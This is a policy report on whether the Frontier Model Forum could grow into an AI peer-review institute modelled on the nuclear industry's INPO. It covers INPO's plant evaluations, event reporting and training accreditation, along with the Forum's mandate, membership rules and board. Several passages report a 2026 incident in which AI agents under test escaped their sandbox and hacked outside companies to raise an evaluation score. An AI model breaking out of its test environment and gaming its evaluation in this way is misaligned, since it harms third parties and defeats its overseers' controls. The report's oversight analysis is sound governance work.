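# The Frontier Model Forum as a possible nucleus of an AI peer-review institute

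## The Frontier Model Forum, INPO and the question of peer review

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is an industry-funded non-profit that works on the safety and security of the most advanced AI models. Four developers of these models, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded it in July 2023. The companies that run American nuclear power plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO evaluates its members' plants on site, collects lessons from events and near misses and shares them with all operators, and accredits training programmes. AI developers have no body that does all this, and the Forum is the closest they have.

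### The Forum and its founding

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any AI system can do. Because that limit keeps moving, the Frontier Model Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the rule loose so that companies somewhat behind the leader could take part.

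The founders announced the Forum jointly on 26 July 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the text of the announcement, lists four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The founders called the Forum "one vehicle" for discussion and action across companies. For the first year, they promised a public library of technical evaluations and secure channels for sharing information about risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the Forum to coordinate best practices and share research. The founders wanted "independent, standardized evaluations" of models, but the announcement does not provide for one company to examine how another runs its safety work.

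The Forum's stated safety purpose met with some scepticism. On the same day, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, described the Forum as a trade organisation and possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum now says it does not lobby. It has also dropped climate and cancer from the founders' list of mandates, keeping best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing.

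### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down. Equipment failures, design weaknesses and worker errors all contributed, according to *Three Mile Island*, an account by ENEC, the United Arab Emirates' nuclear energy company. The accident was the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

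President Carter announced a commission of inquiry in April. John Kemeny, then president of Dartmouth College, chaired the twelve-member commission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Kemeny Commission Report from the pages of Nuclear News*. The commission's *Report of Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) quotes Carter's charge to carry out "a comprehensive study and investigation" of the accident. The commission blamed people and organisations more than machinery, and it wanted companies to change how they operated their plants. INPO's *our history* says those recommendations gave the institute its task of monitoring and evaluating safety standards, including those for management, quality assurance, and operating procedures and practices.

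The utilities had begun earlier. INPO's leaders briefed the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in March 1980, and the briefing is transcribed in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). William Lee, INPO's chairman, told the commissioners that by April and May 1979 many in the industry had seen the need for "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". The reason, he said, was that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned from the accident that this was wrong.

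INPO gives December 1979 as its formal founding date and presents the institute as a response to the Kemeny Commission, while Lee called it an initiative of the industry. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because the utilities started under considerable pressure but nobody ordered them to. They had the idea in the spring, when a presidential inquiry was already under way. The commission then recommended something similar, and on 7 December Carter asked the industry to set safety standards, monitor compliance and show a commitment that went beyond regulation. Lee remarked that those last words could have come from the first write-up of INPO.

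The institute was small at first. In March 1980 it had a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. It had formed two evaluation teams and called their early visits pilots because it was still working out its methods. Its advisory council of outsiders included two former members of the Kemeny Commission, Patrick Haggerty and Thomas Pigford. Lee explained the industry's unusual unity by saying that the utilities now understood that they depended on one another for safety and for the future of nuclear power in the country.

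Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, although membership has always been voluntary. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is a striking concession from a regulator to a private association of the companies it regulates, and it explains much of INPO's appeal as a model for other industries.

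### What peer review and binding review mean

Peer review here means an examination of one operator's safety practice by a team that includes staff of other operators. INPO planned for this from the beginning. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, told the NRC that he wanted mostly permanent employees on the evaluation teams but always some people on loan from the industry, if possible for one to two years each. The loaned staff would bring operating experience to the teams and return having seen good and bad practice at many plants, so the utilities that lent them would benefit too.

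A binding review is one that a member cannot refuse and whose findings it cannot ignore without consequence. A company is not bound if it must admit the reviewers but can safely ignore their report, or if it can escape the consequences of a bad report by declining the visit.

Whether peers conduct a review is separate from whether its results are binding. Two AI labs could exchange review teams with no penalty for ignoring the results, and a government inspectorate could impose binding reviews with no reviewers from industry. INPO's founders wanted peers to do the reviews and the results to matter, but no law required anyone to join, so they needed another source of leverage. In 1980 Lee already expected INPO to certify which plants were eligible for insurance against the cost of replacement power after an accident.

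### Testing a model, auditing compliance, evaluating an organisation

People who call for outside scrutiny of AI labs can mean at least three different activities, and using the word "audit" for all of them causes much confusion.

Testing a model means finding out what it can do or tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum has a technical report on one important kind of test, the frontier capability assessment. It is used to determine whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, for example by making it easier to develop a biological weapon. The result describes a particular version of a model under particular conditions, and may reveal very little about the company that trained it.

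A compliance audit compares what a company did with what a document required of it. For frontier developers, the document is usually a frontier AI framework, the developer's own written policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, counts three American states that have enacted statutes on such frameworks. In its blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI asks for both severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, complained that the blueprint presents its obligations as a list when they are really a sequence whose prerequisites OpenAI has not stated. A simpler weakness of any compliance audit is that a company with an undemanding policy can pass. ARI tries to address this weakness by proposing that the federal government hold published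 frameworks to minimum standards.

Evaluating how an organisation operates is a different job again, and it is the one INPO took on. Wilkinson listed for the NRC what his teams would look at:

- the utility's management and organisation, including its ability to provide technical support;
- procedures, documentation and administration;
- training, and whether operators were actually qualified to run the plant in routine and emergency conditions;
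- day-to-day operating and maintenance practice;
- the utility's own system for auditing itself;
- emergency preparedness, radiological controls and the physical condition of the plant.

Much of that list applies to an AI lab with little change. Reviewers could ask who has the authority to stop a training run, and whether anyone has ever used it. They could ask whether the engineers who run dangerous tests are trained to do so, who reads the alerts at night, and whether the lessons of the last near miss reached the team most likely to repeat it. Reviewers can't answer these questions from benchmark scores, and a written policy may not cover them.

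A security breach in July 2026 shows how much the three activities can differ. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark of their ability to exploit software flaws. The benchmark score would have measured the models' hacking skill, but not the security of the test environment. A compliance auditor would have examined that security only if a policy had specified it. An organisational evaluation would have covered how the company sets up, isolates and monitors such tests, though it might still have missed the problem, since the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

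Lee's admission about the nuclear industry concerned the same gap between complying with rules and running a plant well. A Forum that tested models very well, or checked every member against its own framework, would do useful work but still not be an INPO.

### Why the question is live, and the answers on offer

During 2026 agents from several labs reached real computer systems without authorization. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on an evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement saying that no company or country can easily slow down alone and that the tools to coordinate across the frontier do not yet exist. John Schulman,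 chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it and added that he would like the labs to design these tools voluntarily before the US government steps in. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The new body would be separate from the Forum, which all three companies helped found. They hope to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

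The question is both which of INPO's functions the Forum already performs in some form and what it would still need in order to conduct binding reviews of its members. Even if the Forum already performs many of these functions, the second part remains open, because an organisation can share information and publish good practice for years without gaining the right to enter a member's offices.

Three answers are on offer to the larger problem of who should review the labs:

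- Build on the Forum, by adding review teams and enforceable duties to an organisation that leading developers already fund and govern.
- Build a new industry body, with the power to set and enforce rules written into its founding terms.
- Rely on outside auditors, who are neither developers nor owned by developers, so that no lab has to open its doors to a rival.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to turn the Forum into an INPO. The closest published work, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), studies voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power. It draws four lessons from each industry and turns them into five recommendations for industry consortia, including the Forum, and two for national regulators. It concludes that voluntary schemes can play an important role in governing frontier AI by drawing on the firms'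 own expertise and resources. This supports the general idea, but the recommendations are not a plan for converting a consortium into a review institute. RAND, the US research organisation, has also looked to the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, but for compliance regimes that could make AI developers adopt stronger security standards.

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology focuses on subjects other than industry peer review. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The policy proposals she describes as typical draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. INPO, an association of power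 companies that inspect one another, is a more modest precedent and falls under domestic safety regulation.

Critics of nuclear analogies for AI object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that experts disagree about its risks, and that it changes fast and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be worth making, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear practice would fail in AI. That is a fair defence of studying INPO closely, but it gives no reason to assume that INPO's methods will transfer.

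## How INPO evaluates plants, shares operating experience and accredits training

INPO had 36 staff when its leaders briefed the NRC in 1980. It now has about 305 permanent employees, and people on loan from the industry bring the total to roughly 375. The fullest recent description of their work is a chapter that INPO wrote in January 2025 for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC published in May 2026. An earlier chapter, INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), explains several of the procedures in more detail. Because INPO wrote both chapters about itself, they are better evidence of how it intends its procedures to run than of how well the procedures work.

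### Staff, money and board

Loaned employees usually stay at INPO for 18 to 24 months. Together with liaison staff from member organisations, they make up about a third of INPO's technical staff. A few permanent INPO employees work temporarily at member companies. Utilities also send people for single assignments, such as an evaluation or an accreditation visit. INPO expected about 650 of these short-term peers in 2025, more than twice its permanent staff.

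INPO told the NRC that its operating budget is about $110 million, mainly from members' dues. The board approves the dues each year, and each member pays according to how many nuclear sites and reactors it has. INPO has 22 members, so the average is around $5 million each, though a company with one reactor pays much less than a company with a large fleet.

The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations* give slightly higher figures. INPO had revenue of $118.4 million in 2024 and expenses of $113.1 million. Contributions made up 94.8% of revenue and presumably include the dues, since the filing lists no income from services. Pay accounted for about 60% of expenses. The chief executive received $7.6 million, plus $3.2 million in other compensation. INPO benchmarks its salaries against the industry's because its evaluators need to know at least as much as the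 people whose work they judge. Doing the same would probably be expensive for a similar AI body.

INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies. At least two directors must have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear power station, and at least one must represent a publicly held utility. The board elects INPO's president, who reports to it. The companies that INPO evaluates therefore control it. INPO partly addresses this with an advisory council that now has 10 to 15 outside members, including educators, scientists, engineers and business executives. The council reviews INPO's work and advises the management and the board, but cannot overrule either.

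### Evaluating a plant

An evaluation starts from a written standard, the Performance Objectives and Criteria. Each objective broadly describes a condition that a very well-run plant would meet, and the criteria under it give evaluators more specific things to look for. The current set covers 15 areas. INPO writes the standard with help from the industry and has recently published it jointly with the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

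INPO says its standard is higher than what most plants already do, even though its members help to write it. In 2007 it described the objectives as inherently difficult to achieve consistently and as often going beyond what the NRC requires. It also writes them without regard to any one company's constraints, so if a labour agreement prevents a utility from meeting an objective, the utility has to resolve the problem. INPO is more flexible about method. In guidelines on performance improvement that accompanied the 2005 criteria, it expected members to carry out the intent but accepted that they might do so in different ways.

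Several of the areas, such as maintenance, training and emergency preparedness, were already on Wilkinson's list in 1980. Others include engineering and chemistry, and some cut across departments. A plant could have competent maintenance and operations departments and still get into trouble because they share too little information with each other. Evaluators look at how the plant plans its work, how reliable its equipment is, how it learns from experience and how its managers lead. They also assess its safety culture, which is whether the values and behaviour of leaders and staff put nuclear safety first.

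Each plant has an evaluation about every two years. The evaluations alternate between a WANO peer review and what INPO calls a continuum site visit, so a plant has a full peer review about once every four years. INPO organises the peer reviews in the United States because it runs WANO's Atlanta centre.

Peer review teams have historically had about 18 to 25 people, while a site visit can have as few as four: the INPO employee who follows the plant between visits, a specialist in organisational effectiveness, an INPO representative for the exit meeting and one industry peer. INPO sends more people if the plant's performance calls for them. It introduced this arrangement in 2021, after years of improving results, partly to reduce the burden on strong plants. That seems reasonable as long as INPO can detect a decline early from its data. But fewer evaluators will now visit a strong plant that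 is getting worse in ways the data don't capture.

On a full team, most reviewers come from operating companies. Around 2010 a typical team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest were peers from companies other than the host who joined for one visit. Teams also drew on an executive adviser from the industry and on peer evaluators from the plant itself. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, estimated that some 13,000 experts had worked on the reviews over the years. The same article reports that INPO did not find peer review easy to establish.

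A full evaluation at that time took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks analysing data that the plant had sent in advance and two weeks on site. It then spent a week reviewing and writing up its findings, and sometimes another week going through them with INPO's president.

INPO has since experimented with shorter visits. USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a three-week mid-cycle evaluation at a plant in Minnesota. The full team spent the first week at the plant, then returned to Atlanta for the second week to review its material and start the report. In the third week, a smaller team went back to the plant to validate the findings. The return visit seems useful because it lets the evaluators check their conclusions at the plant before the report is final. INPO changed its mid-cycle visits again in 2021, so this timetable may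 have changed.

The evaluators spend much of their time watching people work. Some go to the plant before the main visit, during an outage or another busy period. The team watches control-room crews in a simulator as they respond to abnormal conditions and emergencies. It also observes refuelling, startups, shutdowns and emergency drills when the schedule allows.

### The exit meeting, the rating and the follow-up

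At the end of the visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, discusses the plant's safety culture and gives the plant a rating. It often adds comments that INPO calls subjective and intuitive. These comments let an experienced evaluator tell the chief executive that something seems wrong before there is enough evidence for a formal finding.

The rating runs from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin to nuclear safety is substantially reduced). It began at a 1983 workshop, where INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for their stations. One indicator was an overall assessment, which was not a sum of points but a judgement by INPO's team managers and senior management, informed by its evaluations. The board then approved an assessment after every evaluation, which INPO shared privately with the chief executive and later turned into a number.

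INPO has described what tends to separate the grades:

- Plants rated 1 or 2 have strong leadership, criticise themselves, do not tolerate complacency and have very reliable equipment. They use training to improve performance.
- Plants rated 3 or 4 may have leaders who set low standards, weak day-to-day operations, broad equipment problems, or staff who lack fundamental knowledge and skills in several areas.

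By 2007 no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. Around 2010 about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. These grades could mean that most plants were very good or that INPO graded generously. INPO defends its grading by saying that the number of plants in the top two grades stayed fairly constant while it raised the standards. Outsiders can't easily check this because INPO keeps the grades of individual plants confidential.

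The written report lists strengths and areas for improvement. The utility must respond to each area for improvement, and the final report includes the specific corrective actions it commits to. At the next evaluation, the team checks whether those actions worked. INPO also counts how many of its findings relate to problems it had already found at the same plant, which is a simple and rather good test of whether the utility is acting on the reports.

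Since 2014, INPO has monitored all stations continuously rather than waiting two years to see how they perform. Each monitoring leader follows about six stations and sends each station's leaders a performance summary twice a quarter. INPO sorts stations into three categories, from routine monitoring to full monitoring, where the station needs a recovery plan with help from INPO and the industry. It also evaluates the utilities' head offices every six years and returns about halfway through to check progress. Head offices set budgets, staffing and priorities that a plant manager cannot change.

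INPO helps plants far more often than it evaluates them. In 2006 American plants had 33 evaluations or WANO peer reviews, while INPO made 289 assistance visits, mostly at the stations' request. If a plant wants to improve part of its maintenance, INPO brings a peer from another plant that does it particularly well. Managers probably find it easier to accept criticism from an organisation that also helps them fix the problem.

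Members may not share evaluation reports outside their own organisations, although the industry's mutual insurer also sees them. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly to evaluators if their words might become public. But if INPO learns that a plant has failed to comply with federal regulations, it first alerts the utility. If the utility does not report the failure, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

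Insurance, pressure from other chief executives and the presence of a regulator all give utilities reasons to act on what INPO finds.

### Sharing operating experience

Serious events are rare at any one plant, so a utility that learns only from its own mistakes will learn slowly. INPO requires stations to report their events and near misses, and it shares the lessons with all of them. Its original system for this is the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, or SEE-IN. In 2007 American plants were submitting more than 2,000 entries a year, about 30 to 40 per station, typically less than 50 days after the event.

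INPO's analysts screened each SEE-IN entry, coded it and judged its significance. If the lesson applied to other plants, INPO issued one of three documents. The least urgent was a Significant Event Notification, followed by a Significant Event Report. The most important was a Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER), which contained recommendations. Members had to evaluate these recommendations and take appropriate action, and INPO's team checked how effective the action had been at the next plant evaluation.

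During one evaluation, team members reviewing a station's response to SOER recommendations noticed a transformer problem that would probably have led to catastrophic failure. The station avoided the failure because an SOER had already described what to look for. Stations also learn from one another without formal recommendations. When one station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, other stations inspected their own generators before anything malfunctioned.

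INPO has since replaced these names. Its operating experience programme now issues INPO Event Reports at four levels, as the institute explains in its chapter for the NRC.

| Level | What INPO sends out | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommended actions after significant events, a critically important issue or an adverse trend | Comply; the recommendations become an industry standard |
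| 2 | Recommendations on an area of concern that applies broadly and matters for safety or reliability | Comply; these too become an industry standard |
| 3 | Notice of important events and their lessons, without recommendations | Review and act as appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of notable trends in equipment, human performance or other issues, without recommendations | Review and act as appropriate |

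Members keep some discretion even at the top two levels. INPO calls compliance mandatory, but complying means evaluating the recommendations and taking appropriate action, which can differ between plants. The evaluation team then has to judge whether each plant's response was good enough.

The deadlines depend on the priority of the event. For prompt reporting, a station has six INPO business days from discovery to share a tentative record. Early reporting allows 30 days from discovery, or until 10 days after the end of the month in which the station discovered the event. A normal report must be complete and final and is due within 90 days. Accepting tentative records is sensible because other plants can start looking for the same fault while the first plant is still working out the cause.

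INPO also looks for patterns that no single report would reveal. The number of scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO traced the equipment causes to four systems, including feedwater, the turbine generator and the main transformer. Stations could not solve the problem alone, so the response also involved head offices and equipment vendors.

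INPO sends detailed event reports to all its members, sometimes with the plant's name in the title, but treats a plant's evaluation results as private. A company can therefore learn a great deal from a competitor's accident without seeing that competitor's evaluation grade.

### One event: the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In 2002, boric acid from leaking coolant was found to have eaten into the steel head of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. That year INPO issued a report, SOER 02-4, describing the damage and the shortfalls in safety culture that had contributed to it. INPO later called the event a defining moment for the American nuclear industry.

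The SOER made recommendations to every plant, including those with no corrosion problem. Stations had to discuss a case study of the event with all managers and supervisors in their nuclear organisations, periodically assess how much respect their organisation had for nuclear safety, and identify and resolve abnormal conditions that nobody could readily explain. The last requirement is the most interesting because it requires managers to pursue odd readings and unexplained deposits.

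INPO reported in 2007 that every American nuclear station had carried out the recommendations and that its evaluation teams had reviewed each station's actions. WANO republished the SOER for operators abroad. In 2003 INPO also began specialist visits on boric acid corrosion and related damage in pressurised-water reactors, the type at Davis-Besse. It said the visits were a response to several leaks that had damaged reactor components.

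In November 2004 the industry produced eight principles for a strong nuclear safety culture, including a questioning attitude, decisions that put safety first and constant examination of nuclear safety. INPO added the principles to its Performance Objectives and Criteria in May 2005, so evaluation teams had written grounds for criticising any plant's safety culture and could raise the matter with the chief executive at the exit meeting. In 2012 INPO replaced the principles with a document it developed with WANO and the NRC.

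Within about three years, an event at one plant had changed the standard for all of them. But Davis-Besse also shows that periodic peer review can miss a serious problem. INPO had been evaluating American plants for two decades by then, and its visits had not stopped the leak, or the complacency around it, from getting so bad. INPO did, however, already have the means to make every other operator look for the same weakness.

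### Accrediting training

The industry founded the National Academy for Nuclear Training in 1985 and put INPO in charge of it. The Academy runs courses, publishes guidelines and coordinates the accreditation of the utilities' own training programmes. Accreditation covers individual programmes, not a plant as a whole. In 2007 it covered 12 types of programme, including those for shift managers, reactor operators, electrical and mechanical maintenance staff, chemistry technicians and engineering support staff.

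Accreditation has three stages. The utility first evaluates its own training programmes against written objectives that INPO and the industry have developed together, and INPO's staff can help it prepare. A team of INPO and industry personnel then evaluates the training on site. Finally, the utility goes before the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which decides whether to accredit the programmes.

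INPO rates plants itself, but an accrediting board that it convenes and supports decides on accreditation. Board members come from a pool drawn from utilities, universities and colleges, industrial training outside the nuclear sector, and people nominated by the NRC. In INPO's 2007 account, each board had five sitting members, at most two of whom could represent utilities. Members from outside the utilities therefore had a majority, whereas INPO's board of directors consists almost entirely of utility executives.

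The accrediting board can award or renew accreditation, or defer a first award. If it finds significant problems in an accredited programme, it can put the programme on probation or withdraw accreditation. In 2006 it renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes before it and put the other 12, at two stations, on probation for six months. Both stations invested in improvements, presented them to the board and had their accreditation renewed.

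In 2007, training programmes had to renew their accreditation every four years. The interval is now six years, although INPO continues to check between renewals that programmes meet the standards.

Accreditation is also the INPO function most directly connected to government regulation. The NRC's training rule, which dates from April 1993, governs the training and qualification of nuclear plant personnel. The NRC accepts accreditation as a means of meeting its training requirements. It said in an annual report on training that monitoring the process "continued to provide confidence" in this arrangement. NRC staff may observe the accrediting board's sessions and, on request, join the teams that evaluate training at the plants. A utility that lost its accreditation would presumably have to meet the NRC's requirements in some other way.

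The NRC probably relies on accreditation partly because outsiders make the decision. An accreditation decision is also easier for a regulator to use than a confidential rating, because a programme is either accredited or not and the NRC can watch the board decide.

### How the functions feed one another

INPO would be weaker if it performed only one of these functions. An event report can recommend an action, but only an evaluation team can find out whether plants have taken it. If the team finds that operators don't understand something, those operators need training.

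In 2004 and early 2005, for example, INPO noticed through several events a weakness in what the industry calls operator fundamentals, the basic knowledge and habits that people need to run a reactor. About 55% of the areas for improvement that its plant evaluation teams wrote on operations in that period also concerned these fundamentals. INPO analysed the events in a Significant Event Report, which listed weak training among the causes, along with too much reliance on procedures and a loss of experienced operators.

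In July 2005 INPO brought together operations and training managers, who found that they first needed to agree on what operator fundamentals were. Groups of operations managers then worked on the causes, and the industry addressed training, crew performance and operators' use of emergency procedures. INPO made 17 assistance visits on operator fundamentals in 2006 and added the subject to its leadership seminars.

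In the autumn of 2016 INPO identified another adverse trend in events involving operator fundamentals. In 2017 and 2018 its teams made more than 20 visits to the stations contributing to the trend, where they watched operators in training and on the job to see what was going wrong. INPO also issued a Level 1 event report, whose recommendations became part of the standard for every plant. INPO told the NRC that performance had since improved and stayed better.

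This history is fairly encouraging, but it also shows that the industry can learn a lesson and lose it within about ten years, as people retire, new operators arrive and managers turn to other problems. A one-off audit would at best have caught the weakness in 2005, but INPO caught it again in 2016 because it was still collecting event reports and visiting plants.

The industry's performance improved over this period. In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, and had six automatic scrams a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic scrams. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and their owners had strong commercial reasons to keep them running. INPO claimed only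 to have contributed to the success, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

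## The Forum's mandate, membership rules, governance, staff and budget

The Frontier Model Forum has about a fortieth of INPO's revenue, and its founders set it up for a different purpose. Most public information about it comes from its website, an annual report and its first-year tax return. They describe the Forum's aims and board fairly clearly but omit some rules that a review institute would need.

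### From four aims to three mandates

The Forum still had its four original aims in October 2023, when it appointed Chris Meserole as its first executive director. Its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gave him responsibility for all four. By September 2024 the Forum's website listed only three, which its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025, calls mandates.

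| Aim in July 2023 | Mandate now |
|---|---|
| Advance safety research and enable independent, standardised evaluations | Advance the science of frontier AI safety and security |
| Identify best practices and help the public understand the technology | Identify best practices and support the development of standards |
| Share knowledge about trust and safety risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and companies | Facilitate information sharing about safety and security among the same groups |
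| Support applications of AI to problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats | None |

Dropping the fourth aim made the Forum a more plausible safety body, because an organisation that promotes its members' products has a reason to be lenient with them. The Forum has also narrowed its focus to serious risks to public safety and security, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks. Its mandates no longer include the aim of educating the public or the phrase about independent evaluations, although the Forum still uses that phrase on its home page to explain the purpose of safety research.

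None of the Forum's mandates, old or new, mentions inspecting, rating or disciplining members. The mandate on best practices comes closest to INPO's work, but INPO also checks whether its members follow the practices it recommends. The Forum only undertakes to "support" the development of standards, and it doesn't say that its members must follow them. The Forum could argue that this mandate covers visits to member firms, because it can't identify good practice without seeing it. Judging a named company would be much harder to justify under the mandate, and the members have not publicly agreed to it.

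### What a company must show to join

OpenAI and the other founders first opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, which they defined as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that definition would have excluded almost everyone, because a model can't exceed the most advanced existing models once it is one of them.

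The current definition, with its 12-month rule, is much looser. A company releasing a model in October 2026 only has to beat what was in wide use in October 2025, even if several rivals have done better since. The faster the field moves, the further a company can trail the leader and still qualify.

The Forum has three criteria for membership, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page set out in June 2025:

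- **Capability.** The company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have processes for assessing the safety of its models throughout their lives, and those processes must be able to delay or suspend deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
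- **Willingness to contribute.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

The safety criteria are demanding for a trade body. A company cannot join if it has no published safety policy or if its safety staff have no way to delay a release. But applicants seem to meet the criteria mostly with documents. The Forum doesn't mention visiting applicants or interviewing their staff, so a company with good written policies but poor safety practices could probably get in.

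The requirement about delays also covers only deployment. It does not mention the power to stop a training run or an internal test, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The Forum has used these rules at least once since its founding, to admit Amazon and Meta, whose membership it announced in May 2024. Both had to show that they were building towards frontier models or already deploying them, and that they had a record of including safety measures in development. The words "building towards" suggest that the Forum would admit a serious developer that did not yet have a frontier model on the market.

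It is less clear who decides which companies may join. The Forum set up an application process in its first year, according to its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, republished by the website Siviq. The Forum wrote on the return that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members" and that each may appoint one member of the board. It was answering a question about who chooses the board, so the statement is probably about board seats rather than admitting companies. The Forum also answered "no" when asked whether any governance decisions needed the members' approval.

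The board therefore most likely decides on applications, though it may have delegated this to the staff. Since each member company appoints one director, existing members would be deciding whether to admit a competitor. This matters little while membership involves only meetings and a fee. If customers, insurers or regulators began to rely on membership, a rejected company could reasonably ask whether its rivals had kept it out for safety reasons.

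### Leaving, and being made to leave

The Forum's published rules do not cover suspension or expulsion. The criteria describe what member firms "must" do, so the Forum may intend them to apply throughout membership, but it does not describe any check after a firm is admitted. It also does not appear to have published a procedure for deciding whether an event like the Hugging Face breach affects a member's standing.

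The Forum's bylaws may well cover expulsion, as bylaws often do, but they do not seem to be public. Asked on the tax form about public access to its governing documents, the Forum wrote that it had spent the year developing them and referred readers to its web pages on eligibility, governance and mandate. Those pages contain no rule on expulsion.

The three-year funding commitment appears to be the only obstacle to a company leaving the Forum. If that commitment applied to the founders and ran from July 2023, it expired in July 2026. For Amazon and Meta it would run until May 2027. A review institute would have trouble if members could leave just before a difficult visit, though doing so might damage a company's reputation.

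The Forum's members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its home page names only the four founders, but this is weak evidence that Amazon or Meta has left, since the annual report lists board directors from both. Its *Publications* page, which also lists news, shows no new member after May 2024 and no departure as of September 2026. The six do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so the Forum, unlike INPO, does not cover its whole industry.

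### Legal form and lobbying

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, which means it is exempt from income tax under the section of the American tax code that covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such bodies exist to further the common interests of an industry. The law allows them to lobby, but the Forum says it does not. Its tax return is consistent with this, reporting that any lobbying expenses in its first year were in-house and came to no more than $2,000.

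The Forum does advise the government in other ways. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it submitted five sets of comments to American officials, on subjects including the misuse of AI models, the White House's AI Action Plan and the security of AI agents. In June 2026 its executive director, Meserole, testified before a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity, and the Forum published his written testimony as *The AI Security Landscape* (2026).

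Answering officials' questions is not necessarily lobbying, and lawmakers would be worse informed without it. But a body that inspected the labs and also represented them in Washington would have to keep the two jobs clearly separate, and at the Forum's present size the same few people would probably do both.

### The board

The annual report names six directors, one from each member:

- Nicole Foster, director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML;
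- Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic;
- Owen Larter, senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind;
- Polina Zvyagina, director of AI policy and governance at Meta;
- Natasha Crampton, vice president and chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft;
- Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI.

At least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs. Judging by job titles, Crampton comes closest to being responsible for how a company builds its products, and none of the six appears to run model training, testing or security. This is a sensible board for an organisation that writes about good practice and talks to governments, because policy heads know what regulators are asking for and can get a joint document approved by six companies.

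The Forum's directors are less suited to overseeing inspections. INPO's directors are nearly all chief executives, so they can order their own companies to do what the board agrees. A head of global affairs would first have to persuade whoever runs research or security, and might not be able to tell whether a reviewer's criticism of a test environment was fair. The members could fix this quickly, since each chooses its own director and could send someone more senior or more technical.

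According to the Forum's tax return for its first year, the company representatives on its board were unpaid and each worked about one hour a week for it. The Forum counted four of its five voting directors as independent, but on this form the word means roughly that they had no paid position or significant financial dealings with the Forum, not that they were independent of the AI companies.

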